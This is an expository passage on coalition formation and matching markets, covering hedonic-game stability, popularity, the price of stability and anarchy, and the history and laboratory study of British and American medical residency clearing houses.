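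The fast algorithm for contractual individual stability corrects one from 2013. Both choose a leader, who either starts a new group with friends or joins an existing group. In the 2013 version, leaders compared the existing groups before working out which friends they could bring, so a leader could join one group and later wish to be in another. Bullinger and colleagues include these friends in the comparison.

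When the minimum group size is two or more, deciding whether a Nash stable outcome exists is NP-hard whenever the maximum size is at least four and larger than the minimum. The complexity remains open when groups must have two or three members.

### Popularity

Agents can also compare two matchings by majority vote, with each agent voting for the one it prefers and abstaining if indifferent. A matching is *popular* if no other matching beats it, and *strongly popular* if it beats every other matching. Popularity does not depend on a particular group moving or on anyone's consent.

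Among the jugglers, A and C tie by two votes to two, since 1 and 2 prefer A and 3 and 4 prefer C. Both matchings are popular. An alternative to A that doesn't keep both 1 and 2 at the clubs loses their two votes and gains at most two others. One that keeps them there can gain at most the vote of whichever of 3 and 4 was inactive in A, and only by losing the other's vote. In any alternative to C, only agents at the clubs can be better off. If 1 and 2 are at the clubs, both are better off, but 3 and 4 are worse off. Otherwise, every agent who is better off has left its partner in C, and that partner is worse off. Since two popular matchings tie, no matching is strongly popular.

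The scramble meets every single-agent stability condition but is not popular. Suppose instead that 1 and 2 get the clubs, 4 has the balls alone and 3 is inactive. Agents 1 and 2 prefer this to the scramble, 3 prefers the scramble and 4 is indifferent, so this outcome wins by two votes to one.

A popular matching may not exist. If only pairs may form, the cycle of three agents has none, because each pairing loses to the next by two votes to one. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, in which majority preferences can form a cycle.

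In *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games*, Gilboa (2026) proved that deciding whether a strongly popular matching exists in an additively separable game is complete for PCW, a class of problems that ask whether one candidate beats all others by majority vote. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether a popular matching exists is as hard as the same question for the core. Strong popularity is different because at most one strongly popular matching can exist, since two would have to beat each other. PCW contains every problem in NP but is probably smaller than the class for the core question.

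If no agent dislikes another, the question is easy, because putting everyone together gives all agents the most they can get, and so only that matching can be strongly popular. Another matching ties with it only if nobody is worse off, which requires that no agent likes anyone in a different group. A strongly popular matching therefore exists exactly when every two agents are linked by a chain in which, for each neighbouring pair, at least one likes the other. In a workshop where everyone likes somebody, this would recommend one large group, which helps little if the participants have to choose between a hike and a bus trip.

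### Choosing by activity and group size

The workshop guests from the first section care which activity they do and how many people take part, but not who those people are. *Group Activity Selection Problems* (Darmann and Lang, 2017) surveys this model, which Darmann and others first proposed in 2012. In its simplest form, guests approve or reject each combination of an activity and a group size. They prefer any approved combination to doing nothing, and doing nothing to any rejected one.

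An organiser may want as many guests as possible to take part in something they approve of. With a single activity, this means finding the largest number *k* such that at least *k* guests approve of a group of *k*. Suppose six senior faculty approve of a bus trip with up to six people, and 12 students approve of one with ten or more. The six faculty could go, or the 12 students. The organiser does best by sending the 12 students, because any larger group would have to include faculty, who don't approve of a group that size.

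With several activities, the organiser can try every combination of group sizes, using a fast algorithm to check whether enough guests approve to fill all the groups at once. For 50 guests and three activities, there are at most 51³ = 132,651 combinations, which is manageable. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of activities, and the problem is NP-hard when the number of activities can grow. Suppose each activity appeals only to three particular guests, and only if all three come. Then giving everyone an activity means choosing trios that together include each guest exactly once, and deciding whether this is possible is a standard NP-hard problem.

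An assignment with maximum participation may be unstable, and a Nash-stable assignment may not exist. Suppose Xavi wants to use the table tennis room alone to practise his serve, and Yara wants to use it with exactly one other person. If Xavi is there, Yara joins him, so he leaves. She then leaves too, and he comes back. If participants can refuse newcomers, Xavi practises alone and the assignment is individually stable.

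A stable outcome is easy to find if nobody ever minds a larger group. Guests who take part in something they approve of then have no reason to leave, whoever joins later, so the organiser can let guests join one at a time until nobody else wants to. This takes at most as many steps as there are guests. But the outcome may be poor. If everybody would enjoy the hike with at least one companion but not alone, leaving them all inactive is Nash stable, because nobody would go first. It is not core stable, because any two guests would gain by going together. A clearing house can avoid this outcome by assigning them all to the hike at once.

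In a simplified version of the problem, guests rank only the activities, and each activity has a minimum and a maximum number of participants. Without minimums, guests can choose in turn from the remaining places, and the result is core stable if nobody can be expelled. Minimums can bring back the familiar problem that some group always wants to switch. Suppose three guests, who don't care who joins them, can choose among three activities that each need exactly two people. Guest 1 prefers hiking to tennis and will not cycle. Guest 2 prefers cycling to hiking and will not play tennis. Guest 3 prefers tennis to cycling and will not hike. If 1 and 2 hike, 2 and 3 would rather cycle. If 2 and 3 cycle, 1 and 3 would rather play tennis. If 1 and 3 play tennis, 1 and 2 would rather hike.

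## How much total satisfaction stability costs

A stable matching, if one exists, may have a lower total satisfaction than the best matching. Two ratios measure the loss. The *price of stability* is the highest total divided by the total of the best stable matching. The *price of anarchy* is the highest total divided by the total of the worst stable matching. A ratio of 1 means that no satisfaction is lost, and a ratio of 2 means that half is lost. For a class of games, each price is the largest ratio among the games in the class.

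For a clearing house that can choose among the stable matchings, the price of stability matters most. The price of anarchy shows what may happen if the agents settle by themselves. In the four-juggler example, the Nash-stable matchings are A and the version of A with agents 3 and 4 exchanged, each with a total of 17; C, with a total of 14; and the four matchings that separate both the friends and the pair who dislike each other, each with a total of 12. The price of stability is therefore 1, and the price of anarchy is 17/12, about 1.42.

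### Four agents in a row

Suppose coalitions of agents a, b, c and d can have at most two members. Agents a and b value each other at 3, b and c at 4, and c and d at 3. All other pairs value each other at 0.

| Matching | Utilities of a, b, c, d | Total | Core stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| a with b, c with d | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | no |
| b with c, a and d alone | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | yes |

b and c each get 4 together and at most 3 otherwise, so they block any matching that separates them. The only core-stable matching therefore pairs them, and the price of stability is 12/8 = 1.5. Compared with the matching that maximizes total satisfaction, b and c gain 1 each, while a and d lose 3 each.

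If the middle pair is worth 3 + ε to each member instead of 4, the stable total is 6 + 2ε, and the price of stability approaches 2 as ε shrinks. When ε is 0, b and c no longer gain by leaving their partners, so the matching with a total of 12 becomes stable and the price of stability falls to 1. Pairing b with c is also stable, with a total of 6, so the price of anarchy is 2.

A clearing house can find a core-stable matching by *greedy pairing*, which repeatedly pairs and removes the two agents with the highest mutual value until no remaining pair has positive value. Each pair is a top coalition of the agents remaining when it is chosen, so no pair can block the result.

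Greedy pairing always reaches at least half the highest total. For each pair in the best matching, greedy pairing either chose that pair or had already put one of its members in a pair worth at least as much. We can assign each pair in the best matching to that greedy pair. A greedy pair has two members, and each belongs to at most one pair in the best matching, so at most two pairs are assigned to it, neither worth more than it is. The best matching is therefore worth at most twice as much as the greedy one. In the row, the pair of b and c, worth 4, is assigned two pairs worth 3 each, and their total of 6 is less than twice 4.

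### Mutual values and larger groups

The same limit holds for groups of any size if values are additively separable and mutual. In *Coalitional Affinity Games and the Stability Gap*, Brânzei and Larson define the *stability gap* as the highest total satisfaction divided by the total in a core-stable matching. They prove that the gap is at most 2 for every core-stable matching in such a game and can come arbitrarily close to 2.

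The proof compares a core-stable matching with any group *G* in the best matching. Since *G* does not block the stable matching, at least one member gets at least as much in the stable matching as in *G*. The proof sets this member aside and repeats the argument with the rest of *G*, which does not block either, until nobody is left. Each member's utility in the stable matching is then at least the sum of its values for the members set aside after it. Adding these sums counts every pair in *G* once, whereas the total satisfaction of *G* counts every pair twice, so the stable matching gives the members of *G* at least half of what *G* gives them.

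Even the matching with the highest total satisfaction is partly stable in these games, because no group within a single coalition blocks it. If part of a coalition gained by splitting off, its members' values for those left behind would add up to less than 0, so splitting the coalition would raise a total that is already the highest possible. A blocking group must therefore include members of at least two coalitions, as the group of b and c does.

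When people can only move one at a time, the price of stability in a symmetric game is 1, because the best matching is always Nash stable, but the price of anarchy has no limit. Suppose Noor is with Pim and Otto is with Rosa, and the two members of each pair value each other at 1. Noor and Otto value each other at 100, but Noor and Rosa value each other at −100, and so do Otto and Pim. If Noor joined Otto and Rosa, she would get 100 − 100 = 0, so she stays with Pim, and Otto stays with Rosa for the same reason. The total is 4, although Noor and Otto together would have 200. They would have to leave their partners at the same time, and Nash stability, unlike core stability, doesn't consider joint moves.

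### One-sided feelings

When feelings are not mutual, requiring core stability can also mean losing almost all of the total satisfaction. In an earlier example, four guests each valued Ines's company at 3, while she valued each of theirs at −2. Suppose Ines also has a friend, Jo, and the two value each other at 1, while Jo and the guests are neutral about one another. The highest total is 6, with everyone together. But Ines would rather be alone than with Jo and a guest, so in every core-stable matching she is with Jo and without the guests, and the total is 2. If the guests valued her at 103 instead of 3, the highest total would be 406 and the stable total would still be 2. Brânzei and Larson use an example of this kind to show that the gap has no limit, even for the best stable matching.

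### The loss in random games

Brânzei and Larson also measured the gap in random symmetric games with 4 to 10 agents. They used whole-number values between −*W* and *W*, generated 1,000 games for each *W*, and searched all the matchings with a program. Every game had a core-stable matching. The table shows the average gap, including for the strict core, where indifferent agents can join a blocking group.

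| *W* | Best core-stable matching | Worst core-stable matching | Worst matching in the strict core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.69 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1.002 | 1.31 | 1.12 |
| 25 | 1.006 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| 125 | 1.009 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 700 | 1.007 | 1.20 | 1.19 |

The best core-stable matching was on average within 1 percent of the highest total, so a clearing house that could find it would lose very little satisfaction. The worst core-stable matching had a much lower total when *W* was 1. With only three possible values, ties are common, and one indifferent agent is enough to stop a group from blocking. The strict core excludes most of these low-total matchings, but it was empty in 27 percent of the games with *W* = 1. All the games were small and had independent values, so the averages are weak evidence about larger groups in which friendships form cliques or chains.

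### When nobody may be made worse off

An organiser might refuse any change that harms someone, however much the others would gain. Such an organiser can improve a matching only until it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that any change that helps one person harms another. Elkind, Fanelli and Flammini (2016), in *Price of Pareto Optimality in Hedonic Games*, define the *price of Pareto optimality* as the highest total satisfaction of any matching divided by the lowest total of any Pareto-optimal matching. A matching with the highest total is always Pareto-optimal, so only the worst case is of interest. Every game has a Pareto-optimal matching, whereas the price of anarchy can't be calculated for a game with no stable matching.

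In additively separable games without dislikes, the price of Pareto optimality is 1. With dislikes, a Pareto-optimal matching can have a negative total, and Elkind and colleagues treat the price as infinite in that case. Suppose agent 1 and each of agents 2 and 3 value each other at 1, while 2 and 3 value each other at −3. If all three are together, agent 1's satisfaction is 2 and the others' is −2 each, for a total of −2. This matching is Pareto-optimal because every alternative takes a companion away from agent 1, who would be worse off. Two agents are enough if feelings are one-sided. If one values the other at 1 and the other values the first at −2, keeping them together is Pareto-optimal with a total of −1.

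Both examples violate individual rationality, but requiring it would not limit the price. If Ines is alone and her four original guests are elsewhere, everyone's satisfaction is 0. Nobody can gain unless Ines loses, so this matching is Pareto-optimal and individually rational. Its total is 0, while the highest total is 4.

The price is 1 if values are mutual and the network of non-zero values contains no cycles. Two groups linked by a positive value can then merge, and a group can split at a negative value, without harming anyone. Every Pareto-optimal matching therefore keeps exactly the positive links.

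### Utilities that are averages

Adding up values favours large groups, since every liked companion raises an agent's total. Two other models use averages instead. Fractional games include the agent itself in the average, at a value of 0, while *modified fractional* games average only over the agent's companions.

In a modified fractional game, an agent can do no better than to pair with its favourite companion. If values are mutual, greedy pairing is therefore core stable even when larger groups are allowed. Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj (2018), in *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games*, prove that greedy pairing reaches at least half the highest possible total, and use an example with four agents in a row to show that no better guarantee is possible. They also prove that every core-stable matching has at least a quarter of the highest total, but leave open whether the true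 limit is closer to a half.

The price of anarchy for the core is at most 2. This follows from an argument in *Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, 2020), although Bullinger applies it only to the output of one algorithm. Take a group of *k* agents in the best matching and find the two members with the highest mutual value. Since these two do not block the stable matching, at least one of them, *x*, gets at least that value there. Each of *x*'s *k* − 1 links in the group is therefore worth at most *x*'s stable utility. Remove *x* and repeat. The links in the group then add up to at most *k* − 1 times the sum of its members' stable utilities. The group's total satisfaction is twice the sum of its links divided by *k* − 1, so it is at most twice what its members get in the stable matching. Adding up all the groups gives the bound.

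The table gives the prices in modified fractional games with mutual values that are never negative.

| Matchings compared with the best | Values of 0 or 1 | Any values of 0 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Best core-stable | 1 | up to 2 |
| Worst core-stable | up to 2 | up to 2 |
| Best Nash-stable | 1 | grows in proportion to *n* |
| Worst Nash-stable | grows in proportion to *n* | grows in proportion to *n* |
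| Worst Pareto-optimal | 1 | no limit |

Nash stability reduces total satisfaction so much here because groups cannot refuse newcomers. Monaco and colleagues describe a popular agent whom one admirer values at 1 and many others value at a tiny amount, and who values each admirer equally in return. Every admirer gains by joining the popular agent, so the only Nash-stable matching puts everyone together. With 101 agents, each agent's satisfaction is averaged over 100 companions, and the total is about 0.02, compared with 2 if the popular agent and the first admirer were alone together.

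The price of Pareto optimality drops to 1 when all values are 0 or 1, because every Pareto-optimal matching then has the highest total. Bullinger proved this, improving on the upper bound of 2 that Elkind and colleagues had shown. In the row of four with all three links worth 1, pairing b with c is core stable and has a total of 2. It is not Pareto-optimal, because pairing a with b and c with d makes a and d better off and leaves b and c as they were.

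With other positive values, a Pareto-optimal outcome can fall short of the best total by an arbitrarily large factor in either model. Suppose the links in the row are worth 1, 200 and 1. Pairing a with b and c with d is Pareto-optimal, since any other matching would make a or d worse off. In the fractional game, its total is 2, while pairing b with c gives 200. This outcome is not in the core, because b and c would leave to form their own pair. Letting a and d veto changes loses nearly all of the possible total here, whereas in the row with 3, 4 and 3 it would have prevented the loss.

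The fractional game has higher prices even when all values are 0 or 1. Elkind and colleagues show that if nobody has more than Δ friends, the price of Pareto optimality is at most 2Δ(Δ + 1), or Δ + 2 if the network is a tree, and that it exceeds Δ − 1/3 for some trees. In *On the Price of Stability of Fractional Hedonic Games*, Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues studied Nash stability in this model, where even the best stable matching can fall short of the highest total satisfaction.

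Core stability can also greatly reduce total satisfaction when agents care about distance within a network. *Two Coalitional Models for Network Formation and Matching Games* (Brânzei, 2011) studies *social distance games*, in which a friend counts 1, a friend of a friend 1/2, someone three steps away 1/3, and so on. An agent's utility is the sum of these values over the other members of its group, divided by the size of the group. Suppose ten people are all friends, and each also has eight friends who know nobody else. If the ten form a group and the other 80 are left alone, each of the ten gets 0.9, and the outcome is core stable with a total of 9. If each of the ten instead formed a group with their own eight friends, the total would be about 48.9.

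In the worst case, this gap grows in proportion to the square root of the number of agents. Brânzei shows that the gap stays below 4 under a rule that forbids forming a new group if doing so leaves somebody alone.

### Agents on a line

*Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (de la Haye, Soheil and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that form around one measurable trait, such as runners who want to train with others of similar pace. Each agent has a fixed position on a line. Its cost is its average distance from the others in its group, its largest distance from any of them, or the share of them beyond some threshold distance. The number of groups is limited. The prices compare total costs, so the total cost of a stable grouping is now divided by the lowest total cost.

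If agents may only swap places, the price of stability is 1 for all three kinds of cost. With average distances, a swap changes the total cost by twice the combined change for the two agents who swap, so a swap that both want always lowers the total. The same holds for the threshold cost. A matching with the lowest total cost therefore leaves no swap that both agents want.

Single moves can raise the total cost. Suppose seven runners at positions 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 8 form two groups, and each runner's cost is the average distance to the others in the group. The total is lowest when the three runners at 1 are in one group and the other four are in the other. But the runner at 4 then has a cost of 3.33 and would have a cost of 3 with the runners at 1, so this runner moves. The resulting grouping is stable, and the total rises from 9.33 to 10. If the cost is the largest distance instead of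 the average, the same move raises the total from 14 to 18. The price of stability for single moves is above 1 for both costs. With the threshold cost, it is 1 if the permitted number of groups is enough to cover everyone with intervals no longer than the threshold, because everyone can then have a cost of 0. Otherwise it can exceed 1.

The worst stable matching can be far worse than the optimal one. Suppose four runners are at position 4 and four at position 6. If two groups each contain two runners of each kind, every runner's largest distance to a groupmate is 2, and moving or swapping would not reduce it. Separating the two kinds would reduce that distance to 0 for everyone, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

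### Room-mates with the least total dissatisfaction

Requiring stability also makes total satisfaction harder to optimise when agents rank possible room-mates and only pairs may form. An agent's *dissatisfaction* is the number of people it ranks above its actual room-mate. Without the stability requirement, a clearing house can quickly find the pairing with the least total dissatisfaction. A fast algorithm by Robert Irving finds a stable pairing if one exists, but finding the stable pairing with the least total dissatisfaction is NP-hard, as Tomás Feder proved in 1992.

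A puzzle about guards shows why. A museum wants as few guards as possible, placed so that every corridor has a guard in at least one of the two rooms it connects. Graph theorists call this the *vertex cover* problem, and it is NP-hard. The following construction turns it into a room-mates problem:

1. For each museum room, create four agents p, q, r and s. Agent p ranks r first and s second, q ranks s first and r second, r ranks q first and p second, and s ranks p first and q second. One stable pairing gives p and q their favourites, which stands for no guard. The other gives r and s their favourites, which stands for a guard.
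2. For each corridor, let the r agents of its two rooms rank each other between their first and second choices. If neither room has a guard, both r agents have their second choices and would rather pair with each other, so the pairing is unstable. If either room has a guard, its r agent has its favourite and stays.
3. Insert many extra people between p's first and second choices. These people come in pairs who rank each other first, so p can never get one of them. A guard now adds far more dissatisfaction than anything else does.

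The stable pairings correspond exactly to the ways of guarding every corridor, and the total dissatisfaction is almost proportional to the number of guards. A fast algorithm that guarantees some approximation factor for room-mates therefore gives a fast algorithm for guards with almost the same factor, and using enough extra people makes the difference as small as desired.

An algorithm can find a stable pairing whose cost is at most twice the minimum among stable pairings. Every stable pairing corresponds to a set of yes-or-no choices, and each rule about them involves only two choices. A linear programme can quickly find the minimum-cost solution if choices may also be half yes and half no. The algorithm keeps the choices that are fully yes or no and sets all the half choices to match one stable pairing. This breaks no rule, and it at most doubles the cost because each half choice already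 included half the cost of yes and half the cost of no.

For years, the evidence that no fast algorithm could do better rested on the *Unique Games Conjecture*, which concerns how hard it is to approximate certain puzzles with constraints on pairs of variables. Subhash Khot and Oded Regev had shown that, if the conjecture holds, approximating vertex cover within any fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a version that a computer can check. It is therefore now a theorem that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed factor below 2 for stable room-mates with the least total dissatisfaction.

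## Whether medical clearing houses needed stability to last

Stability can reduce total satisfaction, but it may help a clearing house last, because no pair of participants has a reason to deal outside a stable one. The best evidence comes from the markets for new doctors, where some clearing houses used stable rules and others did not.

### Hiring up to two years early

These clearing houses were a response to *unravelling*, in which employers hire earlier each year to get ahead of one another. American hospitals ended up hiring as much as two years ahead. British hospitals also hired earlier and earlier in the 1960s, and by the end of the decade some students had posts a year and a half before they graduated. No employer or student can safely stop alone, because those who wait find the best students or posts already taken.

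Roth (1991), in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, describes failed attempts to stop the unravelling by setting common dates. In Britain, fixed dates for applications and offers squeezed a year's difficulties into a much shorter period. In the United States, hospitals began making offers that expired quickly, and by 1949 even a 12-hour deadline seemed too long. The American clearing house of 1952 stopped the unravelling, although students and hospitals were free to ignore it. Until the mid-1970s, about 95 percent of American medical graduates entered it and took the post it gave them. Participation then fell as more couples looked for two posts in the same area.

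### Seven British schemes

After a Royal Commission reported on the British problem, many regions set up clearing houses. Nobody yet knew that the American procedure produced stable matchings, so the regions devised different rules. Roth obtained exact descriptions of seven of these schemes. A British graduate needed two six-month posts, one in medicine and one in surgery, each under a senior doctor called a consultant. The regional markets were small, with roughly 100 to 300 posts in the English regions.

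| Place | Rule | Start | Stable? | Position in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | priority | 1966 | no | abandoned about 1981, after two restarts |
| Newcastle | priority | 1967 | no | abandoned 1981 |
| Edinburgh | priority | 1967 | no | replaced about 1969 |
| Edinburgh | deferred acceptance | about 1969 | yes | in use |
| Cardiff | deferred acceptance | about 1971 | yes | in use |
| London Hospital | highest sum of points | 1973 | no | in use |
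| Cambridge | highest sum of points | 1978 | no | in use |

Both stable schemes survived, and three of the five unstable ones failed. But all three that failed used priority matching, while the two unstable schemes that survived used another kind of rule. The table is therefore stronger evidence against priority matching than against unstable rules in general.

### Priority matching in Newcastle

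In Newcastle, students and consultants ranked each other. The clearing house multiplied the two ranks for each possible pair to get the pair's priority. It first matched pairs with a priority of 1, who had ranked each other first. It then matched the available pairs with a priority of 2, then 3, and so on, breaking ties in the student's favour.

Three consultants, K, L and M, and three students, x, y and z, are enough to show the problem. Each consultant has one post, and for simplicity each student needs only one.

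| Consultant | Ranks students | Student | Ranks consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | x, y, z | x | K, L, M |
| L | x, y, z | y | K, L, M |
| M | x, z, y | z | L, K, M |

K and x rank each other first, so the clearing house matches them immediately. L and y rank each other second, for a priority of 2 × 2 = 4. But z ranks L first and L ranks z third, for a priority of 1 × 3 = 3, so the clearing house matches L with z. That leaves y with M. L and y both get their last choice and would prefer each other, so they are a blocking pair. Deferred acceptance would match L with y and M with z.

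L could have avoided this by ranking y first, which would have lowered the pair's priority number to 2, and y could have done the same by ranking L first. Better still, they could agree beforehand to rank each other first, which would give them a priority of 1 and guarantee the match whatever anyone else submits.

Each such agreement makes the rule worse for those who have none. Suppose a consultant's three favourite students have already secretly agreed to go elsewhere. The fourth would gladly come, but ranks the consultant fourth, behind three others who are also secretly taken. Their priority is 4 × 4 = 16. A student whom the consultant ranks fifteenth but who ranks the consultant first has a priority of 15 × 1 = 15 and gets the post. After a year or two, participants who rank honestly learn to make their own arrangements.

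Private agreements undermined the Newcastle scheme, which the region dropped in 1981. John Anderson, the postgraduate dean there, told Roth that shortly before then, students and consultants submitted only a first preference in up to 80 percent of cases, having already settled the match between themselves. Consultants who kept to the rules often found no one left to appoint. Using the scheme was compulsory, but the organisers could not prevent agreements made before the lists went in.

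Anderson also blamed a shortage of students. Newcastle had 202 posts and at most 130 graduates a year, so consultants at outlying hospitals were anxious to fill their posts early. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, since Cardiff also regularly had more posts than local graduates and its stable scheme lasted. Edinburgh is the closest comparison because it replaced a priority rule with a stable one, but Roth had little information about why the first scheme ended.

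Deferred acceptance also matches a student and consultant who rank each other first, but they have little reason to arrange this because a stable matching leaves no blocking pairs.

Even under the stable schemes, several students and consultants could sometimes all gain by exchanging posts when no single pair could, because each student took two posts. Roth proved that a stable matching in such a market need not be Pareto-optimal. The Edinburgh and Cardiff schemes lasted anyway, probably because finding and organising such a group is much harder than for one student and one consultant to make a deal by telephone.

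### Two survivors that maximised a sum

The schemes at the London Hospital and Cambridge may have come closer than any other real clearing houses to maximising total satisfaction. At the London Hospital, a first choice was worth 20 points, a second 14, a third 9 and a fourth 5. The clearing house added the student's and consultant's points, weighted equally, for every possible pair and used linear programming to find the matching with the highest total. The points measured satisfaction only roughly, since the organisers chose them and gave everyone's second choice the same 14.

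The example of K, L and M shows what this rule does.

| Rule | K, L, M get | Sum of points | Blocking pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | x, y, z | 91 | none |
| Newcastle | x, z, y | 87 | L and y |
| London Hospital | y, z, x | 92 | K and x; L and x |

The London rule separates K and x, although they rank each other first. All three consultants want x most, but x gets the consultant at the bottom of x's own list. In Roth's own example, the matching with the highest sum also separates a pair who rank each other first. It scores 108 points, against 98 for the only stable matching.

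Cambridge asked students and consultants to grade each other A, B or C instead of giving full rankings, and consultants gave their grades after learning how the students had graded them. Pairs were weighted by the consultant's grade first, and the student's grade only broke ties. In Roth's illustration, the weights fall in steps of one from 8 for two As to 0 for two Cs. This is the same as giving 2 points for an A, 1 for a B and 0 for a C, and counting the consultant's points three times. Cambridge therefore maximised a total in which the consultants' satisfaction counted for much more than the students'.

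Neither clearing house simply announced the computer's answer. At the London Hospital, a committee adjusted each solution by hand. In July 1974 the first run gave no second post to several doctors who had finished their first six-month post, so the organisers gave newly qualified applicants less weight and ran the program again.

Roth offers two explanations for why these schemes lasted. The first is social pressure. The schemes served the smallest of the seven markets, each limited to the graduates of a single medical school, where students and consultants often knew one another. F. J. Goodwin, who helped run the London scheme, wrote that the school had no legal right to stop a candidate declining a post, but that declining one "would be considered pretty bad form". A later sub-dean said that much of the goodwill depended on knowing everyone personally and being able to impose a moral obligation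 to comply.

A second possible explanation is that participants adapted to the system. Goodwin reported that around 70 percent of matches in London paired a student and a consultant who were each other's first choice. Such a high share suggests that many had talked beforehand or adjusted their rankings to the system. If so, the final matching might even have been stable. Roth could not check this because he did not have the submitted lists.

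The rule itself also made private deals less useful than in Newcastle, because two people who ranked each other first could still be separated, as K and x are, unless both declared everyone else unacceptable. Roth concludes that clearing houses fail when pairs can easily find profitable ways around them. Instability matters less when nobody can predict it, or when only a large group could exploit it.

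### The same rules in a laboratory

Newcastle and Edinburgh differed in more than their matching rules, so Kagel and Roth's *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* compared the two rules among paid volunteers. Each market had six people playing firms and six playing workers, and half of each side were "high productivity". A match with a high-productivity partner paid about $15 and a match with a low-productivity partner about $5. These amounts varied by up to $1 from partner to partner so that everyone had a favourite.

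Each market had three stages. Both partners lost $2 if they matched in the first stage, $1 in the second and nothing in the third. But a firm could make only one offer per stage, so firms that all waited for the last stage risked ending up with nobody. After ten such markets, a clearing house ran the third stage in the next fifteen. Three groups used deferred acceptance and three used the Newcastle rule, with identical instructions.

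In the last five markets before the clearing house was introduced, early deals cost the twelve participants a total of $7.74 per market. In the last five markets with it, they cost $1.74 under deferred acceptance, the stable rule, and $6.14 under the Newcastle rule. The final matchings had an average of one blocking pair under deferred acceptance and three under the Newcastle rule.

At first, both clearing houses reduced early deals only slightly, because most high-productivity players kept trying to match early. Some failed and had to use the clearing house. Under deferred acceptance, they got good partners, and workers began to refuse early offers before firms stopped making them. Under the Newcastle rule, 14 percent of high-productivity players ended up with a low-productivity partner, compared with 3 percent under deferred acceptance, so it made sense to pay $1 or $2 to match early and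 avoid that risk.

When Kagel and Roth lowered the value of a match between two high-productivity players by $5, the difference between the two rules largely disappeared. Players now lost less from a bad match, and early dealing neither grew under the Newcastle rule nor shrank further under the stable one. An unstable clearing house can therefore survive if participants lose little from bad matches compared with what they would lose by dealing early to avoid them. The main comparison had only three groups per rule, so the exact amounts matter less than the direction of the results, which agrees with what happened in Britain.

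A stable rule can produce an unstable outcome, because the outcome depends on the preferences participants report. In *Clearinghouses for two-sided matching*, Echenique, Wilson and Yariv (2016) ran 120 markets in which eight people proposed to eight others by the steps of deferred acceptance. Everyone could see all the payoffs. Only 58 of the markets, 48 percent, ended in a stable matching. The other 62 had an average of 2.9 blocking pairs. Proposers often skipped the people they liked best and approached someone more likely to accept. Stable outcomes were rarer when the possible partners differed less in value.

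This result weakens the argument that the American match lasted because its outcomes are stable, because applicants there may also leave out programmes they consider out of reach. But the players could not make deals before the procedure began, so the experiment doesn't show whether unstable outcomes lead to unravelling. They also made offers one at a time instead of submitting lists. Echenique and colleagues argue that the two versions are equivalent in theory, and they point to similar behaviour in experiments with lists and in surveys of American applicants.

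### A stable match that collapsed

According to Kagel and Roth, a clearing house can stop a market from unravelling if it produces stable matchings, if it can compel compliance at every stage, or if the drawbacks of early deals outweigh their advantages. Stability is therefore not necessary, and Roth's research on gastroenterologists shows that it is not sufficient either.

American hospitals hired fellows in gastroenterology through a stable clearing house from 1986. Niederle and Roth (2003), in *Unraveling Reduces Mobility in a Labor Market*, trace its end to a decision to train fewer specialists. In the mid-1990s the profession's leaders endorsed cutting the number of fellows by 25 to 50 percent over five years, and training grew from two years to three. The number of applicants then fell by even more than the number of posts.

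| Year | Posts in the match | Applicants | Applicants per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 377 | 658 | 1.75 |
| 1995 | 337 | 433 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 298 | 277 | 0.9 |
| 1997 | 213 | 240 | 1.1 |
| 1998 | 99 | 148 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 14 | not reported | not reported |

In 1996, fellowship posts outnumbered applicants for the first time. Programmes rushed to hire before the next match, and by 2000 the match was no longer held. Programmes began hiring well over a year before fellows started work. The share of fellows who changed hospitals for their fellowship was 9.6 percentage points lower in 2001–2003 than in the later years of the match.

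Some gastroenterologists concluded that a match works only when applicants are plentiful. McKinney, Niederle and Roth (2004), in *The collapse of a medical labor clearinghouse*, tested this with a version of the earlier experiment. The stable clearing house worked whether firms or workers were scarce, as long as the numbers stayed the same. The researchers then removed two of the four high-productivity workers partway through. Use of the clearing house fell by 9 percent when everybody knew about the change and by 30 percent when only the firms knew, because workers who did not realise how scarce they had become accepted early offers they should have refused. In 1996, gastroenterology programmes could see that they had few applications, while applicants knew only that there were fewer posts.

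The players mostly returned to the clearing house within fifteen markets, but the gastroenterologists did not, even though applicants again outnumbered the posts left in the match. They revived it in 2006. A few other groups also left stable clearing houses, including Vancouver law firms in 1995 and American periodontists in 1997. McKinney and colleagues knew of about 100 markets and submarkets with a stable match and only a handful that had abandoned one after years of success. A stable rule seems to make a clearing house much more likely to last, provided applicants feel safe turning down an early offer.

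### The American match in 2026

The main American match for new doctors is larger than ever. According to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026), 53,373 people registered, 875 more than in 2025. The 1,258 couples made up about 5 percent of the applicants who submitted lists, and their match rate was 93 percent. The number of empty posts rose by 389, and NRMP reports 899 empty posts in family medicine. Applicants who needed a visa had a match rate of 54.4 percent, their lowest in five years. The match still attracts doctors and hospitals, but these figures don't measure how many blocking pairs it leaves.

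Hiring no longer unravels, but the rush has moved to applications and interviews. Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, writes that the 1998 algorithm still handles offers and acceptances successfully, but electronic applications have overloaded this earlier stage. Two lawsuits from the summer of 2026 concern that stage, not the matching itself. In one, a company that makes application software accuses a competitor of unfair competition. In the other, a doctor accuses the Association of American Medical Colleges of monopolising application platforms and overcharging applicants, as Law360's *AAMC Gouges Med Residency Applicants, Antitrust Suit Says* reports.

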